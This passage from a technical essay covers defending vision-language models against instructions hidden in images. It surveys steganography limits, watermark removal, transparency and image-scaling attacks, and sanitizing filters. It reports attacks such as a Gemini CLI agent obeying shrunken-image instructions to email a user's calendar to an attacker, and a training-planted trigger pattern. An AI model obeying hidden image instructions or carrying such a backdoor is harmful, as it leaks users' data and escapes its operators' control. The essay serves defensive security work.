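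To see why, suppose Bob reads a single bit by checking whether more than half of a million pixels have an odd brightness. In an ordinary picture, the numbers of odd and even pixels typically differ by about a thousand. Alice can't make the difference much larger if she wants her picture to look ordinary, so a warden who knows the rule can flip the bit by changing several hundred pixels. Li and Craver's law does not apply when Alice and Bob share a key in advance, because the warden then doesn't know which changes would interfere with the message.

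An older square-root law concerns wardens who only watch. As *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) summarizes it, a sender who wants to escape detection can safely modify only about √n symbols in a cover of n symbols. Li and Craver's law applies even if nobody is looking for the message, as is the case with a sanitizer.

Their result also casts doubt on supraliminal channels, which put a message in the obvious content of a picture so that a warden can't remove it without changing what the picture means. A legible sentence in an image is similar. In principle, a few well-chosen pixel changes might make a model misread it. But the law only gives the number of errors the warden needs. He would still have to find the right pixels, and the same errors could garble sentences that the user wants the model to read. The law is therefore much less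 useful against printed words than against faint codes spread over a whole picture.

### Removing a mark without knowing where it is

Developers put watermarks into the output of generative models so that people can recognize that output later. Someone who tries to remove a watermark has the same task as the warden, although here the sender is honest and the remover is the attacker. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the watermark depends on a secret key that the remover doesn't have.

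The first assumption is that the remover can judge quality, meaning how well an output answers the original request. The second is that he can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of them can lead to almost any other good output. He repeatedly makes such a change and keeps it if quality does not drop. A detector with few false alarms must treat most good outputs as unmarked, so this random walk very probably ends at an unmarked one.

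Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three watermarks in text from Llama 2, a model from 2023. Average detection scores, which had ranged from 3.5 to 8.2, fell to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the original text only slightly. The method also removed two image watermarks. The researchers expect removal to become easier as models improve, because better models can be used to assess quality more accurately.

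A sanitizer could work the same way, making small edits to an image and keeping those that leave the useful content intact. It wouldn't need to know where the hidden signal is or how it works. The difficulty is defining quality. Zhang and colleagues require only that the new output be as good as the old one, and state that their method does not preserve the original meaning. If the request was for an essay, they would accept any essay that would earn the same grade.

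This may be acceptable for the photo classifier in the previous section, since one clear picture of a dog is as good as another. But a receipt reader needs the actual digits, so the walk has to stay among pictures of the same receipt. It may still remove a faint signal in the paper's texture, but it must not change the print. If someone has printed an instruction on the receipt, a judge that counts all print as content will preserve the instruction too. Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which only one good output exists and so nobody could have watermarked it. The judge is also a weak point if it is a vision-language model, because it reads the image too and the hidden instruction may work on it.

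### What a fixed receiver can read

A vision-language model has no codebook, so it can't use any of these coding schemes. The bits that survive a sanitizer matter only if they form something the model can read or react to.

Written text is the obvious way to carry a hidden instruction, and an image can hold a lot of it. If each character occupies 8 by 16 pixels, a 768 by 512 pixel image has room for 3,072 characters, or about 24,600 bits. A 60-character instruction takes up 2% of the area. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) tested how densely a model can read text, using a system that stores pages as images to save space in a model's input. With fewer than ten text tokens per image vector, the model recovered about 97% of the text, and with twenty it still recovered about 60%. A 60-character instruction is about 15 tokens, so at the lower density it would need the equivalent of two of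 the 1,536 vectors in the first section's example.

These results come from clean pages and a model trained specifically to read them, so a general-purpose model would probably read less of the text in a noisy photograph. However, a language model can use context to fill in damaged words, which is easy for common English commands and would be much harder for a random password.

Faint letters can survive a lot of noise if they are large. Suppose letters differ from a plain background by three levels, and a filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 25.5 levels, which corresponds to 20 dB. Averaging over a letter with 30 pixels of ink reduces the noise to about 4.7 levels, which is still enough to hide the letter. With 3,000 pixels of ink, the noise falls to less than half a level, and any receiver that can average over the whole stroke can clearly detect the letter. Sixty letters of this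 size fit into the worked example's picture and use less than a quarter of the sender's 40 dB budget.

How well a particular model averages over large faint strokes has to be measured, but shrinking the image before it reaches the model already does part of the averaging. Cohen and Lapidoth's warden would handle this page better than the noise filter does, because he would measure the contrast first, find that removing it is well within his distortion limit, and turn the whole page a uniform gray.

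### Do models decode steganography?

*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) reports that models follow instructions hidden in images even when the instructions are not written out in letters. Pathade hid text prompts by three steganographic methods: changing the least significant bits of selected pixels, changing the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, and using a neural network. He reports an overall attack success rate of 24.3% on eight models, with rates ranging from 14.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 36.8% for the open model MiniGPT-4. All the models he names date from before 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

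There are good reasons to doubt this result, which would require a sanitizer to destroy practically every kind of hidden code. The first method uses a secret key to determine which pixels carry the message. The models didn't have the key, and nobody had trained them to assemble scattered bits into characters. Pathade hypothesizes that vision encoders "inadvertently extract" such information, and he describes how altered patches could influence the model's internal attention. That would explain a disturbed answer, but not how the model would recover a particular sentence. Resizing would also scramble most of the low-order bits before they reached the encoder.

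The neural method is more plausible because Pathade says he trained it against the features of the target models. A picture optimized this way could steer a model without containing a message in any ordinary sense, which would make it an adversarial perturbation. But in his threat model the attacker doesn't need to know the model's internal parameters, and Pathade wouldn't have had them for the commercial models.

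Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Simple visible text on the image succeeded in only 8.2% of attempts, a third of the rate for hidden text, although developers train these models to read visible words. Pathade says that combining the three methods is synergistic, but the combination succeeded in 24.3% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for the neural method alone. He also asked 150 people to pick out the altered images. They were right 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.4% to 57.0%. That interval excludes 50%, so they did significantly better than guessing, but he reports a p-value of 0.089 and concludes that they didn't.

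Part of the effect may come from how he counted successes. He used keyword matching and semantic similarity to detect any clear influence of the hidden prompt, and his scale of success starts at "subtle influence". A better test would hide the same bits in scrambled order, so that the image changes just as much but contains no sentence. If the model still gave the attacker's answer about as often, it could not have been reading the message. Until someone runs such a test, the paper is weak evidence that models decode steganography, and its finding that strong JPEG compression cut the success rate to 11.7% is weak evidence of how well sanitizers work.

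### When a few bits are enough

Engineers who protect military computers faced the problem of short messages decades earlier. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, studied systems that keep secret data apart from less secret data. When a program that handles unclassified data sends an update to a secret database, it needs an acknowledgment to confirm that the update arrived. But a malicious program on the secret side can leak information by varying how long the acknowledgment takes. Removing acknowledgments stops this leak, but then the sender can't be sure its updates arrive. Moskowitz and Kang suspected that many practical systems can never be completely free of covert channels like this one.

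Capacity was the customary measure of the danger, and they showed that it can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, a noiseless channel gets slower with use. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), tends to zero as n grows, and the capacity is zero. Even so, a four-bit message arrives without error after 15 units. In another example, a channel delivers 100 perfect bits and then only noise, so its capacity is also zero.

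Capacity describes the rate for very long messages, but an attacker may want only a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed supplementing capacity with a small message criterion. Under this criterion, an evaluation should also state which short leaks are tolerable, based on the message's length in bits and how accurately it arrives.

The comparable question for an image sanitizer is how short a harmful order can be. "Approve this invoice" has 20 characters, or 160 bits without compression. The 15 dB warden in the table leaves room for two such orders, even though it makes the picture almost unrecognizable. An attacker may also be satisfied if one attempt in a hundred works, whereas capacity concerns messages that arrive almost every time.

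The number of bits needed falls much further if the attacker has influenced the model's training. He could train it to behave normally until a particular faint pattern appears in an image, and then to carry out an order it learned in advance. The image then has to convey only one bit, whether the pattern is present, rather than the order itself. If the attacker wants to choose among 16 prepared orders, it has to convey four bits.

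One bit spread over a whole picture is extremely hard to remove. Suppose the pattern raises or lowers each pixel of the worked example by 2.55 levels, the most the sender's 40 dB limit allows. A receiver that knows the pattern can compare every pixel with it and add up the matches. Even after the warden adds noise at 15 dB, the total exceeds its random scatter by a factor of about 22. A neural network may detect the pattern less efficiently, but that factor leaves a lot of margin. A shift or a crop would hurt the pattern more than noise does, unless the attacker trained the model to recognize shifted and cropped copies. An operator who can't vouch for a model's training therefore has to limit what the model can do with its answer, because the only setting in the table that is certain to remove the trigger also destroys the picture.

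## Cleaning the file and securing the resizing step

Rewriting the file and shrinking the picture are the two steps where a sanitizer can come close to a full guarantee. Published standards define the image file formats, so everything around the pixels is what Fisk and colleagues call a structured carrier. The common resizing algorithms are short formulas. In both cases, a developer can work out exactly which parts of the input can affect the output.

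### Writing a new file

A PNG file is a series of labeled blocks called chunks. A program needs only a few of them to draw the picture. The others are optional and hold data such as author names, descriptions and copyright notices. OPSWAT, which sells file-cleaning software, says these optional chunks are one of the places where attackers hide data. Cameras also write EXIF, a standard block of metadata that can include the time, camera settings and location, according to U.S. Army Special Operations Command's *EXIF Removal* (2023).

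Image files can contain data that no viewer displays. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, some programs add an edit to the file as a layer over the original image, and some files keep older versions so that users can undo changes. Text covered with a black box may therefore still be in the file, where an agent that opens the file with its own tools can find it.

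One file can work in two formats. In the Stegosploit attack, which OPSWAT describes, a script follows the image data in a GIF or BMP file, and a web page loads the file once as an image and once as a script.

A sanitizer can remove all of this without detecting it first, by decoding the file into a grid of pixel values, discarding the original and writing a new file from the grid alone. SANS recommends converting images to another format for a similar reason, but says only that this usually removes metadata. Some conversion programs are designed to copy EXIF data into the new file, so the sanitizer must pass only the pixel values to its encoder.

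If the output is a PNG, a tester can check it completely. The file should contain a header chunk, the image data and an end chunk, with nothing after it. Decoding the file should return exactly the same pixel grid, and running it through the sanitizer again should produce an identical file, a check also used in testing the traffic normalizer norm.

Security companies call this approach content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). The software takes a file apart, keeps only the necessary parts that the format's definition allows, and builds a new file from them. The NSA, the U.S. signals intelligence agency, lists inspection and sanitization guidance for PNG and a separate document for EXIF, both dated February 2018. A separate document makes sense because several image formats can contain EXIF data.

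Rebuilding a file as a PNG preserves every pixel value, along with anything hidden in the pixels. *steganography smudging the invisible ink*, from Glasswall, another CDR vendor, describes pairing reconstruction with a separate step for such data. Neither vendor is an independent source on how well its products work, but an operator who handles only still images can run the checks above instead of relying on the vendors' claims.

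The decoder is the first program to process an untrusted file, so it should run in an isolated process with limits on time and memory. A small PNG can declare a picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, which takes up 7.5 gigabytes once decoded. The sanitizer should therefore check the declared size before decoding and reject anything above its limit. It should also give the new file a neutral name, because a file name can contain instructions. The new file should replace the original everywhere, since cleaning a copy achieves little if a coding agent can still open the upload.

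Removing metadata also removes information users may want, such as copyright notices, capture dates and signed records of where a picture came from. Because a valid date has no room for an instruction, an insurer that needs the date of a photograph can have the sanitizer read that field, check that it contains a valid date and pass it on as a separate value.

### When the user and the model see different pictures

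Some metadata fields change how a picture looks, so deleting them too early can create a mismatch. The sanitizer has to apply these fields to the pixels before it deletes them.

The orientation tag is the simplest case. A phone held upright often stores the photo sideways, with a tag that tells software how to rotate it. A viewer that applies the tag shows the user an upright picture, but a decoder that ignores it gives the model a sideways one. Four of the tag's eight values also mirror the picture, so letters could look reversed to the user but normal to the model.

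A color profile defines which visible color each stored pixel value represents. An unusual profile could map two values 50 levels apart to almost the same white. Text in one value on a background of the other would then be practically invisible in a viewer that applies the profile, but a model whose decoder ignores the profile would receive the text with a contrast of 50 levels. The sanitizer should convert the pixels to a standard color space, usually sRGB, and then remove the profile, so that the text is as faint for the model as for the user.

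Animated files contain several pictures, and the user may see all of them while the model receives only one. Animated PNG also allows a still image that isn't part of the animation and appears only in programs that don't support animation. A browser could play a harmless loop while an older decoder passes the still image to the model. An operator can refuse animated files, or reduce each to a single frame and show the user that frame.

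Researchers have tested transparency most often. A PNG pixel can have a fourth number, alpha, for its opacity. A viewer mixes the pixel's color C with the background color B and displays α·C + (1 − α)·B. A black pixel (0) with 10% opacity appears on a white page (255) as 0.9 × 255 ≈ 230, a light gray. If software drops the alpha value, the model receives 0, which is black. The color values can therefore contain one picture while the opacity values make a different one appear on screen.

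*Transparency Attacks* (2024) shows an image that a person sees as an airplane and a vision model sees as a baby carriage. According to *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), sixteen vision systems misread such images when the researchers first reported the attack. In February 2024, GPT-4 Vision described a falling stock chart when the user saw a rising one. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) reports a 100% success rate without querying the target, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the method to video. The perfect success rate is plausible because the model receives a clear picture of whatever the attacker chose.

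All these attacks depend on software that drops the alpha values. A sanitizer can prevent them by flattening the picture, which means applying the mixing formula with a fixed background and storing only the result. The choice of background matters. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency* notes that the illusion needs an application with a light theme, so a user in dark mode may see something different from the copy flattened onto white. Showing users the flattened copy solves this. Photographs and receipts don't need transparency, so an operator who accepts only those can refuse files that use it.

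### Why shrinking can reveal hidden text

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), by Quiring, Klein and colleagues, found that image-scaling attacks work because many scaling algorithms ignore most of the original picture. For each pixel of the small picture, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the original pixels inside a window, called a kernel, that is σ pixels wide. Neighboring windows are β pixels apart, where β is the original width divided by the new width. If β is larger than σ, the pixels in the gaps between windows have no effect on the result. With the same ratio in both directions, the algorithm then uses at most (σ/β)² of the original pixels.

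The photograph in the first section shrinks from 3,072 by 2,048 pixels to 768 by 512, so β = 4. Nearest-neighbor scaling copies one pixel per window (σ = 1), so it uses 1 in 16 pixels, or about 393,000 of 6.3 million. Bilinear scaling with a fixed kernel of width 2 uses at most (2/4)², or 1 in 4. An attacker can control the small picture by changing only the pixels that the scaling method uses.

The actual share of pixels used can be even lower. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) points out that the popular libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbor scaling when the ratio is an odd whole number, because each window is then centered on one pixel, which gets all the weight. At a ratio of 5, bilinear scaling uses 1 pixel in 25 instead of 4 in 25. An attacker who knows the model's input size can set the ratio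 by choosing the image's size.

Sparse changes are also hard to see. Suppose a hidden letter has to be 200 brightness levels darker than its surroundings in the small picture. Under nearest-neighbor scaling at a ratio of 4, the attacker darkens one pixel in 16, and from a normal distance the eye blends this into an average change of 12.5 levels. At a ratio of 8, the average change is about 3 levels. But if the algorithm gives all pixels in a block equal weight, the attacker has to darken the block by an average of 200 levels, which makes the letter as visible in the original as in the small version.

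### Algorithms that read every pixel

A safe algorithm therefore needs a kernel at least as wide as the ratio and should weight every pixel in it equally. Area scaling meets both conditions because it replaces each block with its plain average. The table shows the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of three libraries. These versions date from 2019, so operators should check the code they run.

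| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Pillow widens its kernels as the downscaling ratio increases, except in nearest-neighbor scaling. The kernels weight input pixels unequally, but neighboring kernels overlap so much that changing input pixels to alter one output pixel also affects others.

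Quiring and colleagues paired 600 photographs with unrelated target pictures, at scaling ratios from 2 to 10. They altered each photograph so that it would shrink to its target, then checked whether VGG19, an older image classifier, assigned the small picture to the target's class. The attack worked against nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, though its success rate fell to 87% against Pillow's bilinear scaling. They also showed full-size attack images to 36 people. The participants missed most of the hidden pictures at ratios above 5 with OpenCV and TensorFlow, but spotted them every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

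Attacks designed for the safer algorithms did no better. When the researchers limited how much the attack on Pillow could change the photograph, to make it less visible, it succeeded in none of 120 bilinear cases and only one of 120 bicubic cases, and that one left obvious traces. Two attacks on area scaling always produced the target but badly degraded the photograph. Their average PSNRs were 8.6 and 6.7 dB, worse than the plain gray rectangle in the previous section's example. Choosing a photograph that already resembled the target raised these figures to 16 and 12 dB, but the target was still visible.

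This protection only makes the attack visible, so it works only if someone looks at the original image. If an agent fetches pictures from the web and no person views them, an attacker can simply write the instruction in large letters.

Area scaling can still reveal a hidden pattern because it averages stored brightness values, which are not proportional to light intensity. A fine checkerboard of black and white pixels looks from a distance like a flat gray of about 188, but the average of its stored values is about 128. A pattern that blends into a gray background at full size could therefore stand out by about 60 levels after shrinking. The sanitizer can avoid this by converting the values to light intensities before averaging and converting the result back.

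### Repairing the pixels the algorithm reads

Some operators can't change their scaling algorithm, for example because the model performs worse with another one. For them, Quiring and colleagues designed two filters that run before scaling. Both identify the pixels that the algorithm will read and replace each one using its neighbors.

The median filter takes a window of 2β by 2β pixels, leaves out the other pixels that the scaling algorithm will read, and computes the median of the rest. With nearest-neighbor scaling at a ratio of β = 4, about 60 of the window's 64 pixels are ones that an ordinary scaling attack doesn't need to change. To force a particular median, an attacker has to change about half of those 60. The random filter copies a random pixel from the window, which is faster but leaves more noise.

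Both filters blocked every ordinary attack. VGG19 recovered the photograph's original class in at least 99.6% of attack images after the median filter and in 88% to 98% after the random filter, depending on the algorithm and library. About 99% of harmless images kept their correct class with the median filter, as did 89% to 98% with the random filter.

The researchers also attacked the filters directly. The median filter failed only when they could change 40% of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20% left clear traces. They concluded that their defense "prevents all possible attack variants".

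### Hiding a small perturbation

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, got past the median filter by hiding an adversarial perturbation, which is a much smaller change than a complete second picture. They used the pixels that resizing ignores to conceal it. Their attack needed only the classifier's predicted labels, and it searched for changes with a large effect after shrinking and a small one before.

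They shrank photographs by a factor of 3, from 672 to 224 pixels per side. A standard attack on the classifier alone succeeded on 53% of the images after 20,000 queries, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. With unprotected scaling in front of the classifier, the new attack succeeded on 90%. The median filter reduced that to 67%, removing over half of the attacker's gain. On a commercial image-analysis service from Tencent, with 3,000 queries per image at a cost of about $1.18, the standard attack had a 22% success rate and the new one 52%.

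A median filter protects better against large changes than small ones. To move a median from 100 to 200, an attacker has to change up to half the pixels in the window, many of them drastically. To move it from 100 to 103, the attacker only has to raise the pixels that lie between those two values, each by at most three levels. Replacing a cat with a dog requires large changes to the median at many points, but an adversarial perturbation can succeed with small ones.

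Gao and colleagues also got past three detectors. Two of them compared the image with a processed copy of itself, and the third searched for regular patterns, but the small perturbations distorted the image too little to trigger any of them. Of the five defenses, only the random filter withstood the attack. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window equal influence, as area scaling does, so there are no especially influential pixels to exploit. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a weak scaling algorithm with a robust one rather than adding a filter to it.

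Both groups' results can hold because they concern changes of different sizes. Quiring and colleagues showed that nobody could hide a whole picture from viewers, while Gao and colleagues showed that a faint signal could still benefit from the weakness in scaling. Hiding readable, high-contrast text is closer to hiding a whole picture, since it requires large changes wherever there is a letter. Area scaling stops attackers from hiding such text between the pixels, but it only removes the extra help that weak scaling gives to adversarial perturbations. The standard attack, which succeeded on 53% of the images without any scaling, would remain possible.

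### Detecting scaling attacks

Scaling attacks alter pixels at regular intervals, and Quiring, Müller and Rieck used this regularity to detect them. When the image is described as a sum of waves, the regular spacing produces peaks at frequencies that the defender can calculate from the image's sizes before and after resizing.

Their best detector identified every attack that replaced the entire small picture. It raised no false alarms on about 290 harmless test images, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. When the attack changed only a small patch, the best method was 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A single line of hidden text also covers only part of the picture, so the 90% figure may be the better guide.

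Attackers who knew about the frequency analysis could evade it. Adding extra peaks to the picture cut the detector's accuracy from 100% to 62%, while 99% of the attacks still worked. Another method shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The researchers argue that this method can't be evaded in the same way because enlarging uses every pixel. It caught nearly all whole-picture attacks but was no better than guessing on attacks limited to small patches. The researchers recommend running both kinds of detector alongside secure scaling.

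### Scaling attacks on commercial AI products

In August 2025 Trail of Bits showed that the old weakness affected current AI products. Its attacks worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant, Gemini CLI, the Gemini API, the developer platform Vertex AI Studio and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. The firm published no success rates, so it's unclear how reliably the attacks worked.

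In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking image. The shrunken version contained instructions, and the agent followed them. It used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken image. It also did not ask for confirmation, because the default Zapier configuration marks the service as trusted and automatically approves all its actions.

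According to a news summary by AllMind, Google acknowledged the research but denied that its product was vulnerable in the default configuration, saying the risk arises only if a user manually disables safeguards. The two accounts are compatible if Gemini CLI normally asks for confirmation and the standard Zapier setup turns confirmation off. A user who followed the setup might not have realized that it removed a safeguard.

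Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system alters an image, it should show users exactly what the model will receive, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large original, so users could not notice the difference. Trail of Bits also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

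It advises against relying on whichever algorithm seems least vulnerable. This partly conflicts with the recommendation of area scaling, but an operator can combine the two. If large photographs are necessary, the sanitizer can use area scaling to shrink them to the exact size the model accepts, so that later software doesn't need to shrink them again. Trail of Bits identified each product's algorithm by sending test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions. An operator can use the same images to check whether a provider still resizes pictures after the sanitizer has finished.

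Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report much higher success against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program repeatedly adjusted an image based on the model's answers and succeeded in 87% or 91% of 100 trials, depending on the search method. But the evidence is weak. They used only 20 images, and their abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%. They call the changes imperceptible, but the average change for one method was about 22 brightness levels per pixel, or 21 dB, which visibly spoils a picture. They also report fewer calls to the model than rounds of adjustment, which is impossible if each round needs at least one call.

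### Text that averaging brings out

Area scaling doesn't protect against images in which the averaging itself makes the text readable. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to build words into busy textures such as foliage and woven fabric. The letters are large areas slightly lighter or darker than their surroundings, so they don't depend on a few influential pixels.

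Averaging reveals letters hidden in a texture because it smooths out the texture, just as it smooths out the noise around the large faint letters in the previous section. If the pixels in a texture vary independently by about 60 levels, shrinking the image by a factor of 8 reduces the variation to 7.5 levels, while a letter 20 levels darker keeps its full contrast.

Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a model didn't report the text in a 512-by-512-pixel image but did report it after the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. They don't claim that people would miss the text. Across four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 59% of 300 images met this test. The rate fell to 18% at 128 pixels per side, 7% at 224 and 6% at 336. Moderate shrinking is therefore much safer than extreme shrinking, although the experiment can't separate the effects of the shrinking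 ratio and the final size.

Reading the hidden text also rarely led to action. Two web agents, one based on Gemini 3 Flash and the other on the 2024 model GPT-4o, took an action related to the hidden instruction in about 4% of cases. The rate was about 2% with images from a simpler generator.

In a separate test on a small open model, the attack succeeded on 68% of 100 images without a defense. The success rate was 67% with area scaling, 67% with a simple median filter, and 69% with JPEG compression followed by area scaling. These results are consistent with the earlier ones on area scaling, which concern signals hidden in pixels that other scaling algorithms overweight.

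Zhao and colleagues' defense, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model finds in the full-size image with the text it finds in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three algorithms. It rejects the image if text missing from the full-size version appears consistently in the smaller ones. ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 24% and rejected none of 70 harmless images. After the image generator was retrained for one round to evade ScaleGuard, the attack succeeded on 15% of images with the defense and 43% without it. A model must read ten versions of every image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

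## Choosing a transformation for signals hidden in the pixels

Even if a sanitizer cleans the file and shrinks the picture safely, an attacker can still hide a signal in the pixel values. To remove that signal, the sanitizer has to alter the picture. Each kind of alteration destroys some signals and leaves others intact, depending mainly on how strong they are and how finely they vary from pixel to pixel.

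### How strong the signal can be

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, altered ordinary images so that models would produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. They changed no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. When the models were asked to caption 100 of these images, the attack succeeded in 74% of trials with GPT-4o, 53% with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 2.5 and 7% with Claude 4.5. A rerun on 1,000 images, without Claude, gave 65%, 54% and 73%. When the models were asked questions about 100 images, the rates were 82% for GPT-4o, 58% for GPT-5, 79% for Gemini 2.5 and 2% for Claude 4.5.

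A language model scored how similar each output was to the attacker's sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success, so the output did not have to match word for word. GPT-4o's captions averaged 0.34 over all trials, so the successful ones can't have averaged more than about 0.46, and many must have been loose versions of the sentence. In the question-answering test, where the target was a short stock answer, GPT-4o averaged 0.82 with a success rate of 82%, so nearly every success was close to exact.

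Ding and colleagues mention no sanitizer, so their results show what happens when the altered image reaches the model with only the provider's own processing. Newer models have replaced all four, and the gap between Gemini and Claude is a reason for operators to test the model they use.

If the attacker changed every pixel by the full 16 levels allowed, the PSNR would be 24 dB. The sender in the capacity calculation had to stay at 40 dB, so this attacker can alter the image much more. A sanitizer that erases only differences of two or three levels would leave most of such a signal in place.

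### Rounding and scrambling the low-order bits

Each color value in an ordinary image is an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. Reducing the bit depth to three keeps only the three highest bits, so all values from 224 to 255 become one value, those from 192 to 223 another, and so on. Any message in the five discarded bits disappears. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that a picture marked in those bits then becomes identical to the same picture without the mark.

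Rounding can also strengthen a signal. On paper with a brightness of 225, letters with a brightness of 222 are practically invisible, but they fall into the next group down, so rounding makes them 32 levels darker than the paper. In a textured area, a change of 16 levels pushes about half the pixels across a boundary and shifts each of those by 32 levels, so the average change is still 16. A safer way to erase faint text on receipts is to measure the paper's brightness and set everything within, say, 10 levels of it to a single value.

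In *Towards Eliminating Steganographic Communication*, Whitehead scrambles the low-order bits instead of deleting them. His method collects the bits from all the places where steganography programs are known to hide data, encrypts them with a random key and writes the result back. Inverting every bit would have changed more of them, but a receiver could have undone that by inverting them again.

He tested the method on 26 publicly available programs, using them to hide text, documents, compressed archives and executable files. The lowest of three scrambling strengths destroyed most of the messages, and the second destroyed all of them. Cleaning a two-megapixel image took less than half a second, and he could see no damage to the pictures.

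This test was easy to pass because a message counted as removed if the extracted file was unusable, and a few wrong bits can ruin an archive or a program. Short messages that the sender repeats many times are harder to destroy. Whitehead also tried five watermarking programs, whose marks he hoped to preserve. Four of the five marks survived at the lowest strength, three at the second and two at the highest. The surviving marks are more relevant than the 26 successes to someone trying to remove a short instruction.

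### Blur, median filters and added noise

A blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, which mostly removes fine patterns but preserves broad ones. If a hidden signal alternates like a checkerboard, raising one pixel by 16 levels and lowering the next by 16, a 3-by-3 window contains five pixels of one kind and four of the other, so a plain average leaves only 16/9 ≈ 1.8 levels. A ten-pixel-wide patch that is 16 levels darker than its surroundings keeps its full strength except near the edges.

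A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its window. Specks and thin lines vanish because they fill less than half the window, while the edges of large areas stay sharp. But the filter removes useful specks along with hidden ones. With a 3-by-3 window, it deletes a two-by-two-pixel decimal point and any pen stroke one pixel wide.

Added noise, by contrast, leaves the signal in the picture but obscures it with random changes. A receiver that can average over many pixels may still recover it, as the large faint letters in the capacity section showed.

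Amritha, Sethumadhavan and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-forensic Approach to Remove Stego Content from Images and Videos*, measured how well filters work against four steganography algorithms designed to be hard to detect. They hid messages of various lengths in 225 small grayscale images, filtered and then sharpened the images, and extracted what was left of the messages. The share of wrong message bits was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all but one of the combinations tested, and random guessing would give 0.5. A light Gaussian blur was enough to reach this error rate while keeping the PSNR between 33 and 40 dB. Combining several filters removed no more of the message and lowered the PSNR to between 20 and 26 dB.

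The exception was a Gaussian blur on smooth images with messages hidden in their JPEG data, which left only 34% of the bits wrong. If the errors fall at random, each bit still carries about 0.075 bits of information, so 10,000 hidden bits could carry a message of about 750 bits with an error-correcting code. Hong (2025), in *Robust steganography*, found that damage to images produces scattered errors of this kind, and that repeating every bit three times corrected them better than a more elaborate code did. The algorithms Amritha and colleagues tested are designed to evade detection, which favors fragile signals, so the near-perfect results are weak evidence that filtering would remove signals built to survive it.

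### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG is a lossy format, so saving a picture as a JPEG alters its pixels. The encoder separates brightness from color and usually stores color at half the resolution. It then divides the brightness values into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, subtracts 128 from each value, and represents each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns. The patterns range from a uniform patch through slow waves to fine checks, and the strength of each is a number called its coefficient.

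Up to this point, the encoder has lost almost no brightness information. The loss comes from quantization, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by an entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies the whole number by the same entry. In the standard brightness table, the entry is 16 for the uniform patch, 11 for the slowest horizontal wave and 99 for the finest checks, because people are less sensitive to fine patterns.

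The table shows what happens to four changes made to a uniform gray block with a brightness of 128, whose 64 coefficients are all zero. The strength of each change is given in brightness levels at the peak of its pattern.

| Change to the block | Strength | Coefficient | Table entry | After division | After rounding | Strength after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine checks | 3 | 12 | 99 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
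| Fine checks | 12 | 48 | 99 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow wave from left to right | 6 | 33.9 | 11 | 3.1 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Whole block brighter | 6 | 48 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

JPEG erases the fine checks even when they are twice as strong as the slow wave, which comes through almost unchanged. The second and fourth changes have the same coefficient, but only one survives because their entries in the quantization table differ.

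The quality setting scales the table, and these entries apply at quality 50 in the widely used libjpeg software. At quality 75, the entry for the finest checks is 50, so the 12-level checks survive and only the 3-level ones disappear. An operator who relies on JPEG compression should therefore choose one quality setting and test with it.

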